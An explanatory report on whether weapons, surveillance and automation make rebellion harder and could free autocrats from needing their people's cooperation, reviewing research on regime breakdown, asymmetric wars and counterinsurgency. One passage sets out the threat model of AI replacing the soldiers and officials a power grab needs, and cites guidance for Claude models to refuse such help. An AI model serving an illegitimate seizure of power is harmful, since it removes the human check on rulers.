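# Whether technology makes war and rebellion harder to win, and whether surveillance and automation could make authoritarian rule stable

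## What rulers need from other people, and the argument that machines could replace them

In this report, "autocracy" and "authoritarian rule" both mean government by rulers whom the people cannot remove through free and fair elections. This includes monarchies, military juntas, one-party states and personal dictatorships. Most states in recorded history have been autocracies, but individual autocracies often fall. One old explanation is that rulers depend on other people, who can stop helping them. A newer argument holds that surveillance, armed machines and automated work could end this dependence. Some who make this argument fear a regime that never falls, which they call stable totalitarianism.

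Nobody can govern a country alone. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "by their opinion". The guards had to think that serving him was right, or at least to their advantage. Fear alone could not keep him in power, because one man can physically overpower only a few others, and people who fear a tyrant are really afraid of those who would carry out his orders.

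Popular support here means the cooperation a ruler needs from others in fighting, policing, informing, paying tax and working, whether or not they give it willingly. A conscript who hates the government but turns up at his checkpoint is supporting it in this sense. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) point out in *New Data Set* that dictators need some support, though not from a majority.

A ruler's needs fall into five categories. They overlap with a well-known list in Gene Sharp's *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), which also includes less tangible things such as legitimacy and the habit of obedience.

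- Force comes from soldiers, police and prison guards. If they refuse orders or change sides (political scientists call this defection), the government's weapons stop protecting it. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, according to the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, the arms changed hands within hours.
- Information comes from secret police, informers and local officials. Without it a ruler may have plenty of troops and no idea whom to arrest.
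- Revenue comes mostly from taxpayers. If enough of them stop paying, the ruler has to find the soldiers' wages somewhere else or risk losing the soldiers too.
- Labour keeps food, fuel and transport moving. A general strike can paralyse an economy without anyone firing a shot.
- Administration comes from the officials who turn orders into permits, payments and arrests. Officials who lose files and miss deadlines can blunt a policy without openly defying anyone. Sharp adds that the more detailed a ruler's control becomes, the more of this help he needs.

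A ruler who loses one of these forms of help can rely on another, at least for a while. Loyal police can force strikers back to work, and a ruler who has lost the cities may still control the army. Sharp therefore stresses that refusal has to be widespread, continue under punishment, and usually come through bodies such as unions, churches or towns that can act independently of the state. A ruler who has broken up such bodies can deal with his opponents one at a time.

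Sharp concludes that all rulers depend on the cooperation of their subjects, which is too strong if it means most subjects. Arendt points out that slaves always outnumbered their masters, but the masters kept control through organised solidarity. A small, united group can rule a larger, divided one. Arendt also doubted that Gandhi's methods would have worked against Stalin or Hitler, and noted that some hopelessly weak governments survived for years because nobody tested them. So the check on rulers is real but unreliable, and much of it depends on the few thousand people with the most direct control over weapons.

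### How autocracies end

Autocracies end in several ways. In a popular uprising, large numbers of mostly unarmed people protest, strike and disobey until the government gives way. In an armed rebellion, an organised force outside the state fights until it takes power or reaches a settlement. In a coup, people inside the state, usually army officers, seize power. Sometimes the ruling elite splits, and one faction throws out the other or makes a deal with the opposition. Sometimes a ruler dies or steps down and his circle cannot agree on a successor. A foreign army can also defeat the regime.

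*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) compiles the endings of more than 1,900 regimes, democracies included, between 1789 and 2016. The two most common endings were coups and changes guided by the incumbents, such as a controlled liberalisation. *Military Rule*, a 2014 review article, reports that insurgency, popular uprising or invasion brings down military strongmen more often than it does civilian dictators or regimes in which officers rule collectively. It adds that the strongmen's rule rarely ends in democracy.

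A ruler can also fall without bringing down the regime, meaning the formal and informal rules that determine who can lead and who has a say in the choice. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, replaced him and the regime survived. When protests drove out Tunisia's Zine Ben Ali in 2011, members of his old elite helped move the country towards democracy. Similar protests against the Shah of Iran in 1979 ended in a new autocracy under the clergy. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 brought down the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

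Technology that freed a ruler from needing his population would protect him from strikes and perhaps from uprisings, but that alone would not make authoritarian rule stable. He would still die eventually, and his colleagues or a foreign army could still remove him before then.

### The argument in six steps

The argument that machines could make a ruler independent of other people runs as follows.

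1. Rule rests on cooperation. A ruler needs other people for force, information, revenue, labour and administration.
2. The power to refuse limits what rulers can do. Because these people might stop cooperating, a ruler has to pay them, persuade them, or at least avoid pushing them too far.
3. Surveillance lets a few people watch many, so a ruler needs fewer informers and can act against opponents before they organise.
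4. Automated force, meaning weapons and policing machines that need few operators or none, lets a few people coerce many.
5. Automated production, including automated office work, lets a state live without its population's labour or taxes.
6. So the limit disappears. Nobody whose refusal matters is left.

Arendt wrote in 1969 that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that only "robot soldiers", which might let one man destroy anyone he pleased at the push of a button, could change that. More recent writers extend the argument from force to nearly everything people do for a state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served human interests partly because they needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could remove each of those needs. This could happen without anyone plotting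 it, since states might automate simply because rival states are doing so or because machines cost less than clerks.

Others worry about people who would do this deliberately. The AI company Anthropic, in its guidance for its Claude models, argues that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies the same reasoning to small groups who seize power, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracy among the main challenges of advanced AI.

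The step from automated force to the end of all limits on a ruler's power assumes that the machines obey whoever commands them. Under Anthropic's guidance, however, Claude should act as one of the "many hands" a power grab needs, and refuse to help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It is not yet known whether designers can make such refusals reliable, or whether a ruler would buy machines that had them. If the answer to both were yes, the fourth step of the argument could be true and the sixth false.

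### What would test each step

To be useful, the claim that rule rests on cooperation has to specify whose cooperation a ruler needs, and how much. One ruler who kept control long after his soldiers, officials and taxpayers had all stopped cooperating would refute the claim, and Arendt thought no such ruler had existed. But if obedience out of terror counts as cooperation, then every surviving government has it, and the claim can never be wrong.

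We can test whether people's power to refuse restrains rulers by comparing rulers who need their people a great deal with those who need them less. Wars offer one comparison, since a government that needs a mass army has a reason to make concessions to the men it conscripts. Consistent with this, *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review by von Knebel (2026), notes that most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars. The review also finds little correlation across countries between a heavily armed citizenry and democracy, so the value of people's service may have mattered more than their ability to shoot at the government. States funded by oil offer another comparison, because they can pay their soldiers and elites without taxing anyone much.

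If surveillance protects rulers, those who acquire it should face fewer organised challenges afterwards. But a correlation between the two could be misleading, since a government may buy cameras because it is rich and secure or because it expects trouble. It would also help to know whether surveillance catches people who could threaten the ruler, since a long list of detainees is only weak evidence that it does.

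Testing whether machines could replace the people who use force on a ruler's behalf requires two kinds of evidence. The first is whether armies that replaced men with machines got better at putting down revolts or only at destroying things. The second is how many operators, mechanics and suppliers the machines still need, and whether those people could bring the system to a halt. The outcome also depends on who else gets the machines. Von Knebel cites predictions that autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside the state within two decades, in which case rulers might have to go on appeasing the public.

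Researchers could partly measure automated production by the share of a state's income that comes from activities employing few of its people, then check whether governments with a high share last longer or concede less. Oil states are the closest existing case, though they still rely on human soldiers and officials, and many also rely on foreign workers.

Automation would remove this limit on rulers only if it covered everything essential at the same time. If a ruler replaces his soldiers with machines but needs two hundred technicians to keep the machines running, those technicians gain the power over him that the army used to have. This is a serious gap in the argument, since automating 95% of a function still leaves the ruler dependent on the people who do the other 5%.

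Partial automation could still change a good deal. Geddes and colleagues discuss a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others about the "winning coalition", the group whose backing keeps a leader in office. The smaller that group, the more the leader can give each member, and if it is also small compared with the pool he could recruit from, he can buy strong loyalty quite cheaply. By that reasoning, a ruler who needs two hundred technicians instead of two hundred thousand soldiers can make every technician rich. But two hundred people can also conspire more easily, and each of them is harder to replace. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

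### Winning wars and removing rulers

Writing about weapons and liberty often conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether the stronger side wins more often than it used to, whether anyone wins decisively, and whether a ruler's own people can remove him.

Vietnam was an asymmetric war, meaning that one side had several times the material power of the other, and the side with far more firepower failed. In Tunisia in 2011, Ben Ali fled after weeks of protests, even though his state had the weapons and most protesters were unarmed. In France in 1968, nobody had matched the government's arms either, yet a student revolt shook it so badly that de Gaulle went to his generals for support. According to Arendt, he had to win that support with concessions because commands would not have been enough.

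How often wars end in decisive victory is another separate question. Suppose cheap drones inflict heavy losses on any army that advances, so that invasions stall, wars drag on and few end in a clear win. A dictator with hostile neighbours would be safer from invasion, but his own guards might be just as likely to turn on him. Someone who looked only at battlefield results could easily conclude that the weak had gained on the strong if the weaker side was defending, or the opposite if the stronger side was.

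### What past cases can show about a new technology

Much of the evidence on these questions comes as base rates, meaning how often an outcome has occurred across a class of past cases, such as the share of armed rebellions that won. A base rate is a good place to start a forecast because it stops one vivid case from standing in for all the others. Geddes and colleagues call these rates "base odds" and warn that precise predictions about a single country remain difficult. Base rates also depend on how researchers count cases. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, while Djuve and colleagues split that period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Across the country-years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. Regimes therefore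 look much more fragile in the second dataset, even though the two describe the same countries over the same years.

A base rate is a guide to the future only while the conditions that produced it last. Every autocracy in these datasets relied on human soldiers, police and officials, so we cannot tell directly from the figures what would happen to one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the importance of human participation in general is hard to see because "we have never seen its absence". Still, the record is a reason for caution about confident predictions. Arendt noted that theorists had been saying since the start of the twentieth century that modern weapons were making revolution increasingly unlikely, and that seventy years of revolutions had followed. She made an exception for robot soldiers because all earlier weapons, however destructive, had needed people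 willing to use them.

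## How often the much weaker side wins a war

Vietnam, Algeria and Afghanistan often come up in arguments about whether a determined people can outlast a powerful state. People remember these wars because the powerful state gave up in all three, so they don't show how often the weaker side wins. Estimating that rate requires counting who won in every war where one side was far stronger.

The best-known count is Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). It covers 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least five times the power of the other. Most come from the Correlates of War, a long-running academic database. The weaker side won nearly 30% of the 197 wars. In a later book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft splits the record into fifty-year periods. Weak sides won 11.8% of these wars in 1800–49, 20.5% in 1850–99, 34.9% in 1900–49 and 51.2% in 1950–99. The political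 scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found a similar trend in guerrilla wars alone.

### What counts as weak, and what counts as winning

Arreguín-Toft measures a country's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the total for strong countries because they usually have commitments elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in uniform, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 in uniform. With roughly ten times the people and ten times the troops, the United States had about 100 times North Vietnam's power, or about 50 times after halving. Adding the allies who sent combat troops brings the ratio to about 53 to 1.

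Multiplying the two numbers makes a gap look larger than people would normally describe it. A country whose population and army are each a little over three times its enemy's passes the 5:1 test.

The measure also leaves out weapons, training and money, so "weak" means small. By this measure, Japan was the weak side when it beat China in 1895, and so was Israel when it defeated three Arab armies in six days in 1967. The better army won both wars, so neither is evidence about guerrillas. Donated arms are left out too, so the ratio for Vietnam excludes everything that China and the Soviet Union sent to Hanoi.

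The definition of winning matters at least as much, because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. His list includes 44 wars that began in 1950 or later and have a recorded outcome, and he counts 23 of them as losses for the strong side. Three of those 23 (the Korean War, the 1965 war over Kashmir, and the fighting between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70) ended with the front lines roughly where they had started. Treating those three as draws lowers the weak side's share of wins since 1950 from 52% to 45%. He also lists Sri Lanka's war against the Tamil Tigers as a government failure that ended in 1990, although the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers in 2009.

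The rule is reasonable for a study of great powers, since a great power that cannot beat a small opponent has failed in its aim. It suits the study of autocracy less well, because a ruler can fight rebels in the hills for twenty years without beating them and still stay in power.

### Why a strong country gives up

Many of the weaker side's wins since 1945 came in insurgencies, which are long armed struggles in which a non-state group avoids pitched battle and seeks civilian support. The incumbent is the government or occupying power that the insurgents fight. When a foreign incumbent lost one of these wars, its army could usually have kept fighting. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) explains why such incumbents stopped by comparing what each side stood to lose.

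The war decided who would rule Vietnam. No Vietnamese army was going to invade the United States, so Americans weighed the war against everything else they wanted from their government. Mack calls such a war total for the weaker side and limited for the stronger. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Insurgents cannot destroy the enemy's army, but they can win by surviving and inflicting losses until the enemy's public turns on the politicians running the war.

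According to Mack's figures, the stronger powers that lost used little of their strength. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were less than 0.25% of the American population. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, which broke the French government's will to stay in Indochina, involved only 3% of the French forces there. In Algeria, the French army smashed the rebel network in the capital and eventually had 400,000 men in the country, but France gave up within four years of winning the Battle of Algiers. The army's use of torture in that battle had helped turn people in France against the war.

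Most of the losers in these examples were democracies, where voters and newspapers can press a government to end a war. The Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack accepts that closed regimes face less of this pressure, but points out that Soviet leaders also had more at stake, because they feared the example would spread through Eastern Europe and into the Soviet Union itself. Resistance in both countries collapsed too fast for Soviet losses to build up. Autocracies also lost the will to fight when wars dragged on. Portugal's ruling elite argued for years over whether its African wars were worth continuing, and in 1974 army officers overthrew the dictatorship. The Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989.

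Arreguín-Toft raises two good objections to Mack's argument. First, strong countries often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought the Boers because it thought the sea route to India, and therefore the empire, depended on the Cape. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. Second, if a big gap in power reliably produced a big gap in stakes, weak sides should have won about as often in 1830 as in 1970, and they did not. Mack's argument applies only if the weak side survives long enough for the strong side's losses to mount, and it does not explain why weak sides became better at surviving.

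### Whether strategy explains the trend

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match up. A direct strategy aims at the enemy's ability to fight, usually by destroying its army in battle, while an indirect strategy aims at its will to fight. An indirect strategy means guerrilla war for the weak side and what he calls barbarism for the strong side, which is systematic attacks on civilians through reprisals, concentration camps or bombing.

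If both sides take the same approach, the strong side should win quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. If they take opposite approaches, the weak side can avoid the strong side's full force and prolong the war, which gives the political pressures Mack described time to take effect. The results fit this prediction. Strong sides won 76% of same-approach wars, while weak sides won 63% of opposite-approach wars. Opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for same-approach wars. Even without outside support, weak sides were about three times as likely to win an opposite-approach war as a same-approach one.

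The Vietnam War included every combination of direct and indirect strategies. American bombing of the North, an indirect attack on a country defending itself directly, failed to change Hanoi's aims. American firepower destroyed North Vietnamese units in pitched battles until Hanoi learned to avoid such battles. Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas killed many civilians and drove others towards the rebels. The Phoenix programme seriously damaged the guerrillas by hunting down their local leaders. Arreguín-Toft considers the North militarily defeated by 1969, but by then the war had lasted much longer than Americans had been led to expect.

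Changes in how armies trained supposedly explain the trend over time. After 1945 the great powers built forces for a tank war in Europe, while rebels in Asia, Africa and Latin America copied Mao's guerrilla methods. Mismatches between the two sides' methods therefore became more common, rising from 5.9% of these wars in 1800–49 to 22.2% in 1950–98.

That increase is far too small to explain the trend. If weak sides win 24% of same-approach wars and 63% of opposite-approach wars, the mix of wars in each period tells us how often they should have won:

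| Period | Opposite-approach wars | Weak-side wins this mix predicts | Weak-side wins recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 5.9% | 26% | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 10.1% | 28% | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 16.1% | 30% | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 22.2% | 33% | 51.2% |

The changing mix of wars would account for a rise of about six percentage points in the share won by the weaker side, but the recorded rise is 39. For weak sides to have won the recorded share after 1950, roughly 70% of the wars would have had to be mismatches. Arreguín-Toft also counts each phase of a war as a separate contest, and on that count weak sides win 78% of the mismatched ones. Using those rates raises the predicted share for the last period to only 35%.

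Most of the change was in same-approach wars, where the theory gives no reason to expect any. In the article's list of cases, the strong side failed in 2 of the 30 same-approach wars that began before 1850 and in 12 of the 30 that began in 1950 or later. Those 12 include Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. (The article's text describes Vietnam as an opposite-approach war, but its list classifies it as same-approach.) Arreguín-Toft argues that a strong side can use brutality to beat guerrillas in the field and still lose the peace, as France did in Algeria. That may well be true, but the theory does little to predict who wins if it needs this exception for its most famous cases.

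So matching strategies help to explain which wars the weak won, but something else made them win more often. The book lists several possible causes, including the spread of modern small arms, the growth of nationalism, and the rivalry between the superpowers, which gave many rebels a sponsor. Arreguín-Toft also considers the idea that authoritarian states fight better, because they can hide losses and shoot soldiers who hesitate, and that the weak win more often because there are now fewer such states. But Portugal and the Soviet Union had those advantages and still lost.

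The kind of war also changed. Many of the nineteenth-century cases were colonial conquests, while eight of the 23 wars since 1950 that are counted against the strong side were wars of independence from France, Britain or Portugal. Those empires are almost entirely gone, so this part of the trend cannot continue, and it doesn't show how dictators fare against their own people.

### Fewer clear victories

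Attackers in general have also become less likely to win. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, studied 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991. The side that started the war won 73% of the time up to 1900, 43% after that, and only 33% after 1945. Defeats rose from about 20% to 39%, and ties and other unclear results rose more steeply, from about 6% to 28%.

Attackers with at least three times their opponents' capabilities won only 62% of their wars. Lindley and Schildkraut measure capability with an index that includes military spending, energy use and steel production, so it reflects more than numbers of people. They conclude that governments increasingly miscalculate when they go to war. Another possible explanation is that attacking has become harder and governments have been slow to notice.

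The two databases that Lindley and Schildkraut use disagree about who started the war in 22 of the 79 cases. One of them names Poland as the initiator of the Second World War, because Poland took the first military step under that database's rules. The attackers' success rate after 1900 is between 38% and 53%, depending on the definitions. The rate falls over time under every definition, so the decline is probably real.

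The political scientist Page Fortna also found that more wars were ending in draws, and suggested that war might be becoming a less effective way to settle disputes. She also considered the possibility that recent wars may look undecided only because not enough time has passed to see who won. Sri Lanka's war with the Tamil Tigers, for example, would have looked undecided in 2001, but the government won it in 2009.

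Civil wars show an even sharper shift. In *How Civil Wars End*, Howard and Stark found that about 55% of the civil wars that ended between 1946 and 1989 ended in victory for one side, compared with 18% in 1990–2001 and 22% in 2002–13. Negotiated settlements were the most common ending in the 1990s, at 38%, and then fell to 32%. Many other wars died down until fighting killed fewer than 25 people a year. The cause of the shift may have little to do with armies. Howard and Stark argue that civil wars tend to end in the way that outside powers think they should. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each wanted their clients to win outright. Afterwards, the United States and its allies pushed for negotiations, even where their own side might have won.

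The attacks of September 2001 made governments less willing to negotiate with groups they regarded as terrorists. After 2001, groups on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations were involved in only about 11% of the civil wars that ended in a settlement or faded away, compared with about 41% of those that ended in victory or were still going in 2013. Groups on the list may have been harder to bargain with even before they were listed, so the label may explain less of the gap than Howard and Stark suggest.

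Since 2010, civil wars have ended at a rate about a quarter lower than in 1990–2009, and more of the countries where they ended have returned to war, usually against new groups. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, spread across 35 countries. The number of international conflicts rose from four to eight in a single year. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports that deaths in fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, fell to about 14,500 in 2025, the fewest since 2013.

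The number of wars in progress can reach a record because new wars start or because old ones fail to end, so a record does not by itself show that weaker sides are winning. But under Arreguín-Toft's rule, every lopsided war that fails to end counts as a loss for the stronger side, so widespread stalemate would look like frequent victory by the weaker side.

### Rulers who cannot go home

A foreign government can lose a war against insurgents by deciding to withdraw. The French government gave up Algeria and went on governing France. A dictator fighting his own people cannot withdraw and stay in power. He may be able to flee, as Ben Ali did, but most of his officers and officials cannot, and they have reason to fear what the winners would do to them.

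Mack saw this limit on the argument in 1975. White settlers in Rhodesia had broken with Britain rather than accept majority rule, after which the war became a struggle for survival on both sides. Mack expected such settlers to be "a more formidable enemy" than the much stronger country they had come from, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force. The same reasoning applies to any ruler who expects to lose everything if he is defeated.

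White rule ended through negotiation in both Rhodesia and South Africa. Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, count both among the rare civil wars that ended in a power-sharing deal. They studied 70 completed wars since 1955 in which rebels tried to take over the central government. Governments won 57%, sometimes with a few concessions. Rebels took power in 24%, and another 13% ended in power-sharing. Foreign intervention suppressed the remaining 6%.

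That 24% is a better starting point for thinking about revolts against rulers than the 51% for weak sides in general. But many of the governments it covers were democracies, and the wars did not have to be lopsided. Counting only badly outmatched rebels would probably lower the figure. Arreguín-Toft's list also suggests that such rebels rarely overthrow governments. Of the 23 wars since 1950 that it counts against the strong side, only two clearly ended with rebels driving a national government out of its own capital: Cuba in 1959, and Ethiopia in 1991, when the government fell to an alliance of rebel movements at the end of the Eritrean war. The list does not include every revolution, though. It omits the Sandinistas' overthrow of Nicaragua's government in 1979.

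Separatists did better than rebels who wanted the whole country. The rebels won control of their region or substantial self-government in 40% of the 48 finished separatist wars that Fearon and Laitin examined. A ruler can concede a province and stay in power, so his position is a little more like that of a foreign power that can withdraw.

Fearon and Laitin use a simple model to explain why compromise at the centre is so rare. In each round of fighting, the government may win, the rebels may win, or neither may win, and the chance of neither winning is *p*. A round of fighting costs each side *c*. A side that loses for good suffers *d* in every later round, through prison, persecution or worse. The two sides can stop fighting and share power, but the model assumes that one of them will soon seize full control, and that it can then pay a cost *k* to destroy the other. The number δ, between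 0 and 1, measures how much each side cares about the next round compared with this one. If *k* is low enough for the winner to go through with it, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war only when

2*c* ≥ *pd* + *k*(1 − *pδ*).

The left side is the losses the two combatants together avoid by not fighting for a round. The right side grows with *d*, so the worse defeat would be, the more painful the war has to become before either combatant will risk a deal. Each may intend to destroy the other out of prudence, because a surviving rival could restart the war. The model is about civil wars, but it may also explain why occupiers settle more easily, since the people who governed a colony are not usually executed when they lose it.

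A ruler who refuses to give up can still lose if the balance of power changes. In a random sample of 30 civil wars, Fearon and Laitin found that wars commonly ended because one side gained or lost foreign support. Sponsors sometimes abandon a side that is already losing, so their withdrawal is not always the cause of defeat. Even so, a rebel victory alone does not prove what a population can do without outside help. Governments can also depend on a foreign patron's money or air force, and can lose both for reasons unrelated to their own people.

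All these rates also overstate the chances of an average discontented population. A group that expects an army to crush it will usually not fight, so the weak sides that do go to war tend to have some reason for hope, such as mountains to hide in, a friendly border or an enemy busy elsewhere. The counts also miss most revolts that fail early. Arreguín-Toft included only wars that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle, which excludes a conspiracy that the police break up in one night. Fearon and Laitin note that their success rates apply only to rebellions that grew into civil wars, and that the rate for all would-be rebels is surely much lower.

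Better surveillance could reduce rebels' chance of taking power while raising their recorded success rate. Suppose that 100 groups plan a revolt, 20 get as far as civil war, and 5 of those win. The recorded success rate, which counts only the groups that reach civil war, is 25%. If the government gets much better at finding plotters, perhaps only the 4 best-hidden groups get as far as war, and 2 of them win. A group that plans a revolt now has a 2% chance of taking power, down from 5%, but the recorded success rate has doubled to 50%.

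## Why armies with more machines lost more often to guerrillas

Guerrillas spend most of their time among civilians and usually dress like them. Before a government can arrest or kill the guerrillas, it has to work out who they are, which researchers call the identification problem. Heavier weapons do little to solve it, because a tank crew can destroy any house in a village and still not know which one has rifles under the floor.

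Stathis Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) is the best-known account of why this matters. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) ranks it as arguably one of the two most influential contributions to its field. Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, which punishes people for their own actions, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes them for where they live or which group they belong to.

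Selective violence deters because people can avoid it by staying out of the war. Suppose an army punishes 30% of the villagers who help the rebels and, by mistake, 2% of the others. Helping the rebels then raises a farmer's risk of punishment by 28 percentage points. If the army instead doesn't know who is helping and burns every fifth house, the farmer's risk is 20% whatever he does, so staying out of the war doesn't make him safer. Helping the rebels may even be safer if they can warn their friends before the soldiers arrive.

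Most of the information for selective violence comes from civilians who name their neighbours. Kalyvas argues that people take this risk only if they expect the army to stay and protect them. Informers are therefore easy to find where the government already has most of the control, and scarce where the two sides are evenly matched. Some informers also lie, perhaps to get rid of a creditor or a rival in a land dispute.

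Studies of recent wars mostly support this account. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro found that insurgent violence in Iraq rose after American and allied forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. In Afghanistan, people who reported that Western forces had harmed them were less likely to support those forces and more likely to support the Taliban.

Chechnya is an exception to the rule that indiscriminate violence backfires. Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled, more or less at random, with similar villages that it had not. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about a quarter relative to the others. Yuri Zhukov's *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)*, which Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace* discusses, argues that moderate violence feeds a rebellion, but that violence past a certain threshold can leave it unable to recruit.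 A dictator who has no voters or free press to worry about is more likely to cross that threshold, so the risk of backfiring may offer people the least protection under the most dangerous governments.

### The fall in government victories

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson used the identification problem to explain why guerrillas became so much harder to beat. They studied 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Each killed at least 1,000 people, including at least 100 on each side, and in each the rebels fought as guerrillas, making hit-and-run attacks in small groups.

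Lyall and Wilson recorded a win for the government if it destroyed the insurgents' organisation or ended the war without making political concessions. They recorded a draw if the government granted some of the rebels' demands, and a loss if it granted all or nearly all of them. Great powers won nearly 81% of their wars before the First World War and 40% after it. Other states' win rate fell from 80% to 33%.

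The later figures make governments look more fragile than they were, because a ruler who made concessions but stayed in power did not count as winning. Fearon and Laitin counted some such cases as victories and found that governments won more often than not. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, also found that governments tended to win guerrilla wars, although these lasted longer than other civil wars. Definitions do not explain the large fall in win rates since the nineteenth century, because Lyall and Wilson applied the same ones to both periods.

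Their explanation starts with how nineteenth-century armies got their supplies. Every few days, soldiers on campaign had to buy, beg or steal grain, fodder and water from the country they marched through, and they needed local people to show them the way. This was often brutal, but it put soldiers in constant contact with civilians, and they learned who lived where, who had money, and whose sons were missing. Because the army bought some of its supplies, officers could also offer or withhold trade.

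A mechanized army brings in its fuel, spare parts and rations from outside. It needs large bases for its vehicles, often far from where people live, and its soldiers leave those bases in armoured vehicles. It also has fewer soldiers to send out on foot, because vehicles need crews and mechanics. The army becomes safer and faster but learns less about the people around it. *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Caverley and Sechser, 2017) describes the result as a choice between hitting people indiscriminately and letting the rebels operate more or less freely.

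Lyall and Wilson measured mechanization by the ratio of soldiers to motor vehicles in a state's army. They found that states with more vehicles per soldier were more likely to lose. So were states fighting as foreign occupiers and states whose opponents had outside support. Rough terrain, a popular explanation for guerrilla success, made no detectable difference.

This measure describes a country's whole army, which may be very different from the part that fought. A government could keep its tanks on a hostile border and send infantry into the hills, and Lyall and Wilson would still count its army as heavily mechanized. So they also compared two American divisions that served in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division, which was built around tanks and armoured carriers, was based around Tikrit. The 101st Airborne Division, which had far fewer armoured vehicles and did much of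 its patrolling on foot, held Mosul. According to Lyall and Wilson, the 101st learned more about its area, used force more selectively and faced less violence.

Comparing two divisions of the same army in the same year removes many of the differences between one war and another. But Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, where many people had lost jobs and status when he fell, while Mosul had a large Kurdish minority that had welcomed the invasion. The commanders also differed. David Petraeus, who led the 101st, had a strong interest in counterinsurgency and quickly organised a local council and spent money on reconstruction. Two divisions are too few to show how much of the contrast came from the vehicles.

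### How much the vehicles explain

The fall in victories is, by itself, poor evidence that mechanization caused it. Motor vehicles arrived after 1850, but so did radio, mass nationalism, cheap rifles and the Soviet Union, any of which could explain some of the change. Success rates also fell more for other states (47 percentage points) than for the great powers (41 points), although the great powers generally had more machines. If machines were the main cause, we would expect the opposite, unless something else also lowered the poorer states' success rate.

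Paul MacDonald's *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013) looks to colonial history to explain why armies began losing to guerrillas more often. Before 1914 colonial armies often fought one clan or kingdom at a time, with help from its neighbours, and recruited much of their infantry locally. Their opponents seldom had a foreign sponsor. By the 1950s rebels could present themselves as a nation, appeal to the United Nations and get rifles from Moscow or Beijing. On this view nineteenth-century armies won because they had local allies and isolated enemies, not because they foraged, and they would have kept winning after they adopted trucks if those conditions had lasted.

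The colonial explanation and the one based on vehicles can both be partly right. Local allies supplied information, so an empire that lost them would have struggled to identify guerrillas even if its soldiers had travelled on foot. But vehicles probably contributed much less to the defeats than the fall from 81% to 40% suggests.

Caverley and Sechser studied how long civil conflicts last, which avoids having to decide who won. They found that mechanized ground forces are associated with longer campaigns, which supports part of Lyall and Wilson's case. But a longer war is not necessarily a lost one, as Balcells and Kalyvas's findings on guerrilla wars show.

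*Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) found no clear evidence that more mechanized armies kill more civilians, which we would expect them to do if they could not tell rebels from civilians. The study covered conflicts between 1989 and 2016 and measured mechanization as the number of armoured fighting vehicles per hundred soldiers. It followed each pair of opponents over time, so that fixed features of a war, such as its terrain, could not distort the result. Going from no armoured vehicles to nearly five per hundred soldiers, about the 90th percentile, was associated with roughly 80 fewer deliberate killings of civilians by the government, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or an increase.

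The same increase in armour went with 190 more civilians killed by rebels, or 590 after Mehrl adjusted for factors such as population and income. He suggests that armour makes the government stronger in battle, which draws civilians to its side as the likely winner, and that the rebels then use terror to control them. He thinks government killings stayed about the same because armoured troops know less about whom to target but also have less need to coerce civilians, and these two effects cancelled out.

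That may be right, but an estimate this imprecise would look the same if neither effect existed. Armies acquire vehicles slowly, so a method that relies on changes within each war has little variation to use. Mehrl's finding is evidence against the strong claim that tanks reliably turn an army against civilians. It is weaker evidence on whether tanks help a government win, since he did not study outcomes. He cites research in which imports of heavy weapons allowed governments to kill more rebels, and the rebels then became more likely to give up.

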